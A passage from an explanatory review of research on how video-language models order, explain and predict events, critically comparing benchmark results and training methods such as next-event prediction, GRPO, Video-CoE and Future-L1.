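Poor perception explains at least as much of the gap. When the whole video is visible, a model only has to compare an explanation with what it can see, yet GPT-4o answered only 60.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The researchers also gave LLaVA-Video people's descriptions of the beginning and end for 150 questions about the hidden middle. Its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.0%, and to 68.6% when people also described how the two parts differed. People reached 90%, so better descriptions solved only part of the problem.

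The correct answer to a question about the hidden middle of a video was an explanation that fitted the beginning and the end, whether or not it was what happened. The "hard" questions were those where the annotator rejected all of these explanations after seeing the full video. GPT-4o scored 57.0% on the hard questions and 67.1% on the rest. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models struggle with unpredictable events, but the answers marked correct on the hard questions describe things that did not happen, so the answer key may also be less reliable.

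Models can still use some script knowledge when tested on surprising videos. In "fail" videos, for example, somebody usually falls over or breaks something, and a model that recognises the genre can expect that. *When Perception Collides with Priors* uses a stricter design, with questions about both what happened in the video and what would normally happen.

### Motives across a sequence of pictures

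A person's motive is a cause that no picture shows directly. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer motives from 1,000 picture stories with accompanying text. In one story, a woman sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone. Curiosity is a reasonable explanation at first, but two pictures later the phone shows a family photograph, which makes loneliness more likely.

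The test uses two lists of motives from psychology, Maslow's eight broad needs and Reiss's sixteen more specific desires. Some questions ask for a label from a list, and others offer four descriptions that fit the story. More than one answer can be correct, and an exact match requires choosing all the correct answers and no others. A random choice among the 15 combinations of four descriptions would match about 7% of the time. Always picking one description would do better if most questions have only one correct answer.

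On the story-specific questions about broad needs, people exactly matched the answer key 78.6% of the time and the best model, Phi-4-multimodal, 52.9%. On specific desires, people scored 63.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 30.7%. Phi-4-multimodal's lead on broad needs is surprising for a small model, and may be because it tends to pick one answer while most of the stronger models pick too many. On a measure that gives partial credit, Grok 4.1 Fast came first with 55.0% and Phi-4-multimodal scored 42.8%.

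The pictures often add little. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 54.0% on the partial-credit measure from the text alone, which includes descriptions of the images. Gemini 3 Flash depended more on the pictures. Without them, its exact matches fell from 35.7% to 13.6%, but its partial-credit score fell only from 53.7% to 49.2%. The pictures seem to help it discard extra answers more than find a plausible one.

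Script knowledge helps a lot in inferring some motives. For example, someone who picks up a fork probably wants to eat. Models did best on motives such as eating, safety and romance, which a single scene can reveal, and much worse on status and independence, where the evidence is more likely to be spread across the story.

Chung and colleagues also report that no model answered every question correctly in more than 0.8% of the stories, and they conclude that models can't keep track of motives throughout a story. Without a human score for whole stories, the 0.8% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. People matched the key on about 68% of questions, and a story has about 16 questions on average. If their errors were independent, people would get all 16 right only about 0.2% of the time (0.68¹⁶), though stories with fewer questions would raise their overall rate.

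### Causal reasoning or visible change?

Ballout and colleagues concluded from their SPLICE results that models are better at causal reasoning, as in making dough, than at "contextual" reasoning, as in replacing a printer's toner cartridge. But the steps in the printer video depend heavily on one another, because the printer has to be opened before the cartridge can come out. The order is often looser in making dough, where a cook can add either the flour or the water first. A model that tracked these dependencies well should therefore do better on the printer video.

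The sports videos are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Ballout and colleagues classify 138 videos of activities such as pole vaulting and weightlifting as tests of spatial reasoning, but these videos also show obvious causes and effects, as when an athlete jumps, rises and comes down. Gemini 2.0 Flash ordered only 37.0% of them correctly, compared with 76.1% for people and 19.2% for guessing. The athlete looks much the same before and after the jump, so a model that sorts clips by visible progress should do badly on these videos and on the printer, and well on the dough.

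Visible change is therefore the better explanation, but this doesn't show that models lack causal knowledge. A model might put the printer clips in the wrong order and still answer correctly that the cartridge could not have come out while the door was closed. Asking second-level questions about the same videos would help to show whether models have this knowledge.

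## What training on event prediction changes

A training study can show whether two tasks draw on the same ability. If a model trained to predict events also gets better at ordering shuffled clips, the two tasks probably have something in common. A model that improves only on the kind of test it was trained for may just have learned how that test's questions and answers are written. Researchers have raised scores on FutureBench, the multiple-choice prediction test, by more than 20 points, but have rarely checked whether other abilities improved too.

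### Four kinds of practice

Wang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on 3,000 examples of a single task: captioning, multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions or next-event prediction. The videos for every task came from the same sources. The prediction copy saw only the beginning of each video and learned to describe the rest, while the other copies saw whole videos.

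Training data for event prediction is easy to make because the rest of each video shows what happened next. Wang and colleagues described and cut the videos in the same way as for FutureBench, and used the description of everything after the cut as the text to predict.

The table shows accuracy on four tests that Wang and colleagues class as temporal. The last column leaves out FutureBench.

| Practice | TemporalBench | TempCompass | SeedBench-R1 | FutureBench | Average of four | Average of other three |
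|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 73.8 | 37.1 | 52.6 | 49.7 | 48.8 |
| Captioning | 37.0 | 72.2 | 33.6 | 55.8 | 49.7 | 47.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 32.1 | 65.5 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 47.7 | 43.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 36.6 | 74.0 | 35.4 | 58.8 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| Next-event prediction | 38.6 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 61.3 | 53.5 | 50.9 |

On FutureBench, a model trained on multiple-choice questions scored nearly as high as a copy trained on prediction (60.3% against 61.3%), and with 1,056 questions a one-point difference could easily be chance. The multiple-choice training used only whole videos and never required the model to predict anything. A gain of 8 points on FutureBench is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at predicting events.

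The two copies may have improved for different reasons. The prediction copy wrote descriptions and never practiced choosing between options, so skill at multiple choice can't explain its gain. It may have learned to predict events, or it may have become familiar with the style of the descriptions, which FutureBench also uses.

The two copies differ more clearly on the other three tests. Training on prediction raised the average score on those tests by 2.2 points, while training on multiple-choice questions lowered it by 5.2. This is the best evidence that training on prediction teaches something useful beyond FutureBench, but the effect is small. More than half of the published rise from 49.7 to 53.5 comes from FutureBench.

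It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain concerns the order of events. SeedBench-R1 tests prediction of the next action towards a goal, which is close to the training task. The score on TemporalBench rose by 3.2 points, but when Xue and colleagues reversed its short videos, the same model's score fell by only about 2 points. On TempCompass, where reversal lowered the model's score by almost 17 points, training on event prediction raised it by only 0.9.

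That small gain on TempCompass did not recur in another of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, where prediction training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 73.8% to 69.9%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 49.9% to 61.1% on FutureBench but fell from 69.3% to 61.5% on TempCompass. Its average across four tests still rose, so the average alone does not show the loss on TempCompass, which depends more on order.

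### Predicting backwards, and a harder test of motion

Wang and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to watch the end of a video and describe what came before. This copy scored 66.2% on TempCompass and 31.2% on SeedBench-R1, well below the untrained model on both. If practice at prediction gave a model a better general grasp of event order, practice at the reverse task should have helped too, because someone who knows that people light birthday candles before blowing them out can use that knowledge in either direction.

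The researchers call forward prediction "deduction" and suggest that it teaches the model more because it is more demanding. The label doesn't really fit, since the beginning of a video doesn't guarantee what follows. Forward prediction may simply teach the model what usually happens next, which is directly useful on SeedBench-R1 and FutureBench. Each task apparently had only one training run, so neither explanation is well established.

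A stricter check used TOMATO, a set of 1,484 questions about details of motion such as direction, rotation and speed. Before training, the model scored 26.9%. Plain prediction training raised this to 28.57% and training on open-ended question answering raised it to 28.50%, so the two differed by about one question. The best variant of prediction training, which also taught the model to imitate another model's written reasoning, reached 29.3%. Each figure is the best result from several sizes of training set, which tends to exaggerate gains, and even the largest gain, 2.4 points, could be chance.

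The TOMATO category closest to event order covers subtle visual signals of order or timing. The untrained model scored 44.3% on it, while models given the four variants of prediction training scored between 28.6% and 40.0%. Judging by the percentages, the category seems to have only about 140 questions, so some of these drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

Training on more examples did not reliably help either. Beyond about 5,000 examples, scores on most of the tests levelled off or fell, though TOMATO scores tended to keep rising. In their 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues suggested that too much training on prediction alone might cause the model to overfit. The final version of the paper places more emphasis on the limited variety of the videos.

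### Rewarding the right option

In the experiments so far, the model learned by imitating example texts. Reinforcement learning instead has the model answer each question several times and makes the better answers more likely. A common version, GRPO, compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

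Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If one of four answers is right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answer gets an Aᵢ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the reward depends only on the chosen option, a model that picks the right option because its wording resembles the question gets the same reward as one that works it out from the clip.

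Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions made in the same way as FutureBench, each with one or two missing events. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.8% on FutureBench items with one missing event, and from 49.8% to 62.7% on items with three. But the model sometimes relied on similar wording in the question and the options, and its average score on three general video tests fell by about 2 points. The researchers did not report how this model did on the other temporal tests.

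The improvement on items with three missing events suggests that the model learned more than the exact form of the practice questions. The difference between practised and unpractised forms is less certain, because Su and colleagues list much lower scores for the same method on the practised forms (66.2% with one missing event) and slightly higher scores on the unpractised forms.

Some examples from models trained to write predictions also raise doubts. In one video, the camera shows a dog-grooming shop from outside, then the grooming, then products for sale. The trained model correctly answered that more products would appear before a final shot of the building, and Wang and colleagues present this as an example of sensitivity to the order of the video. But in its written reasoning, the model predicted that contact details would appear on the screen, and it never compared the four options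 before answering "B".

In another video, the model made a script error despite its training on prediction. Someone was still adding ingredients to a drink, but the model predicted that the person would shake the bottle next, reasoning that this is a common step in making cocktails.

### Video-CoE: writing down the events first

In *Video-CoE* (March 2026), Su and colleagues tried to stop models from matching answer options, which they had seen untrained models do. Their method requires the model to list the events that have already happened before it makes a prediction. The list, an "event chain", gives a start time, an end time and a description for each event.

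Training has two stages:

1. A larger model receives the video and the correct future event, and writes an explanation of how one leads to the other without discussing the wrong options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learns to imitate 2,000 of these explanations.
2. The model practises on 2,000 FutureBench training questions with reinforcement learning. It has to write an event chain before it answers.

The reward in the second stage has three parts:

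reward = α × accuracy + β × chain + (1 − α − β) × similarity

Here α and β are weights. The chain part checks that the model used the required format and listed about the right number of events. For the similarity part, a program cuts out each piece of video the model marked and measures how well it matches the description. Without this check, a model could earn the chain reward by inventing events.

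The table compares this method with ordinary training. The last column comes from a separate test without answer options, where a judge model picked the best of the five models' answers to each question.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FutureBench (%) | AVEP verbs right (%) | Judged best without options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary imitation | 64.4 | Not tested | 7.9 |
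| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| Video-CoE, first stage | 65.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 |
| Video-CoE, both stages | 75.0 | 12.2 | 32.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 14 of the 22 points gained on FutureBench. But when questions had no answer options, the judge preferred the answers of the model trained this way less often than the untrained model's. This would be expected if much of the gain came from skill at multiple choice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the judge considered the quality of the reasoning as well as the prediction. The same model had also written the explanations for Video-CoE's first stage, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

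The event chains seem to have contributed little. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 73.9% when the target chain length was one event, 74.6% with three and 71.4% with five. The model therefore did almost as well with one-event chains, which contain no order, as with three-event chains. Sampling more answers per question made a much larger difference, raising accuracy from 60.6% with two answers to 74.6% with four. Removing the similarity reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, which could be chance.

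Su and colleagues also found that training increased the model's attention to the pictures, but this increase didn't track accuracy closely. Attention rose on 93% of samples after the first stage and on 77% after both, although the model trained in both stages scored 9 points higher on FutureBench.

Video-CoE got 12.2% of the verbs right on the AVEP test set, double the untrained model's score. This isn't directly comparable with the 75.0% on FutureBench, because AVEP has no answer options. Video-CoE was also trained on 5,000 examples from AVEP's own training data, so the improvement is not transfer from FutureBench. On what appears to be the validation set, the specialised system EventFormer still scored higher, with 22.7% against Video-CoE's 18.8%.

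Training helped more with identifying the participants in the next event. The trained model named 94% of the correct participants, up from 57%, but only half of those it named were correct. It had partly learned to name more people and objects, which raises the score even if the model is no better at predicting what they will do.

### Future-L1: reasoning partly without words

Jiang and colleagues argue that models lose useful detail when they turn a video into words. "The girl leans towards the cake", for example, doesn't record how close her mouth is to the candles. Their system, Future-L1 (June 2026), therefore alternates between words and internal visual states. Normally, a model generates a word, which becomes part of its next input. Future-L1 can instead use a list of numbers from its own processing as input, usually for no more than four steps at a time.

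During the first stage of training, these numbers have to resemble an encoded version of a real later frame:

loss = text loss + 0.1 × average of ‖h − e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state, e is the encoded future frame, and ‖h − e‖² is the squared distance between them. After this training, the model has to produce such states without being given future frames. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, states that resemble those from successful attempts, and states that change from one visual step to the next.

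Future-L1 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on FutureBench from 61.0% to 85.4%. Jiang and colleagues also trained text-only versions on the same examples, which helps show how much of the gain depends on visual input.

| Stage | Text only (%) | With visual states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.0 | – |
| After imitation | 65.0 | 73.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 77.7 | 82.8 |
| Imitation, then DAPO | 76.3 | 83.8 |
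| Imitation, then DAPO with rewards for visual states | – | 85.4 |

Text-only training reached 77.7%, so about two-thirds of the 24-point gain did not require visual states. Most of that two-thirds came from reinforcement learning on the type of question used in FutureBench. With the same GRPO training, visual states added 5.1 points, which is probably a real difference. The special rewards for those states added 1.6 points to the DAPO score, but this gain may be due to chance.

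Before reinforcement learning, the visual states seem to help more (73.2% against 65.0% for the text-only version), but the choice of training examples may have favoured them. Jiang and colleagues selected 50,000 examples in which seeing real future frames had helped the untrained model answer. The text-only version trained on the same examples without those frames, so it trained mainly on questions where text was known to be insufficient. With 50,000 randomly chosen examples, the visual version scored 68.4%. Training a text-only version on random examples too would have made the comparison fairer.

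It is also uncertain whether the visual states work as pictures of the future. They differ from one step to the next, and the model uses more of them on items with more missing events. This fits the idea that the states represent successive scenes, but they could also just allow extra computation. Replacing them with states from an unrelated video would help settle this, but Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have tried it.

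On TwiFF-Bench, where the model writes its own answer, the improvement was smaller. The average score rose from 2.44 to 2.52 out of 5 after imitation and to 3.04 after reinforcement learning on 20,000 similar examples. Oddly, the imitation examples added 12 points on FutureBench but only 0.08 on TwiFF-Bench, even though they came from TwiFF's own training collection. One explanation is that a model can more easily raise its FutureBench score without forecasting much better.

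### How close the practice was to the test

None of the FutureBench videos appear in Wang and colleagues' training set, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. But the practice questions used for reinforcement learning were made by the same process as the test questions, from the same video sources and with the same style of answer options. Video-CoE and Future-L1 used the same kind of 2,000-question set. If correct options tend to be more detailed, or to repeat words from the stated ending, a model can learn that pattern in training and use it on the test, even though the videos are different.

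Chen and colleagues designed VepAgent's reward to discourage the model from choosing answers by their wording. Part of the reward depends on how closely the correct option resembles the question compared with the other options. The system can also retrieve extra frames or enlarge part of a picture. With only 4 billion parameters, it reached 81.4% on FutureBench and 70.2% on NEPBench, but it too was trained on the training portions of the benchmarks.

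The simplest check would be to give the trained models FutureBench questions without the videos. The text-only baseline of 32.0% comes from o4-mini, which did not have this training. If Future-L1 also scored about 32% without the videos, its gain would have to depend on them. If it scored 55%, much of the gain would come from the wording of the questions. Wang, Su, Jiang and their colleagues do not appear to report this result for any trained model.

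Some evidence suggests that the gains don't come only from practice with a particular question format. Future-L1 gained 29 points on interpolation items, although the practice set described by Wang and colleagues contains none. Video-CoE gained about 21 points on these items. The models evidently learned something that carries over between types of FutureBench question, but GPT-4 wrote the answer options for every type.

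### Missing tests of ordering and cause

None of these studies reports results on SPLICE or TempVS, the main ordering tests, or on MECD and similar tests of cause and effect. The closest result is in *Causality Matters*, where Wang and colleagues report a score on TempCompass. That test covers event order, action, speed, direction and changes in attributes, but they give only the overall score. Su and colleagues leave other video tasks to future work, and Jiang and colleagues tested only the two prediction benchmarks. MEEL, which Tao and colleagues trained on event sequences, improved on question answering, prediction and storytelling, but those test sets overlap too much to show broad transfer.

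Prediction practice may not help with ordering. Wang and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged, as did Jiang and colleagues in the imitation stage, so their training could change how a model uses visual information but couldn't recover details the encoder had missed. On SPLICE, failure to recognise the steps seemed to be a large part of models' difficulty with ordering.

Prediction training could even make script errors more common. Wang and colleagues split their training videos at points where the earlier scenes made the later ones easier to predict. This is sensible for teaching prediction, but it leaves fewer surprises to learn from. A model trained this way gets plenty of practice at predicting the usual next step and little at detecting when events have departed from it.

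Testing the same model on videos with rearranged events, before and after prediction training, would show whether this happens. When GPT-4o made a mistake in the earlier experiment with such videos, it usually gave the normal order of events. If prediction training increased that tendency, a model could score higher on FutureBench while becoming worse at reporting the order of events a video shows.
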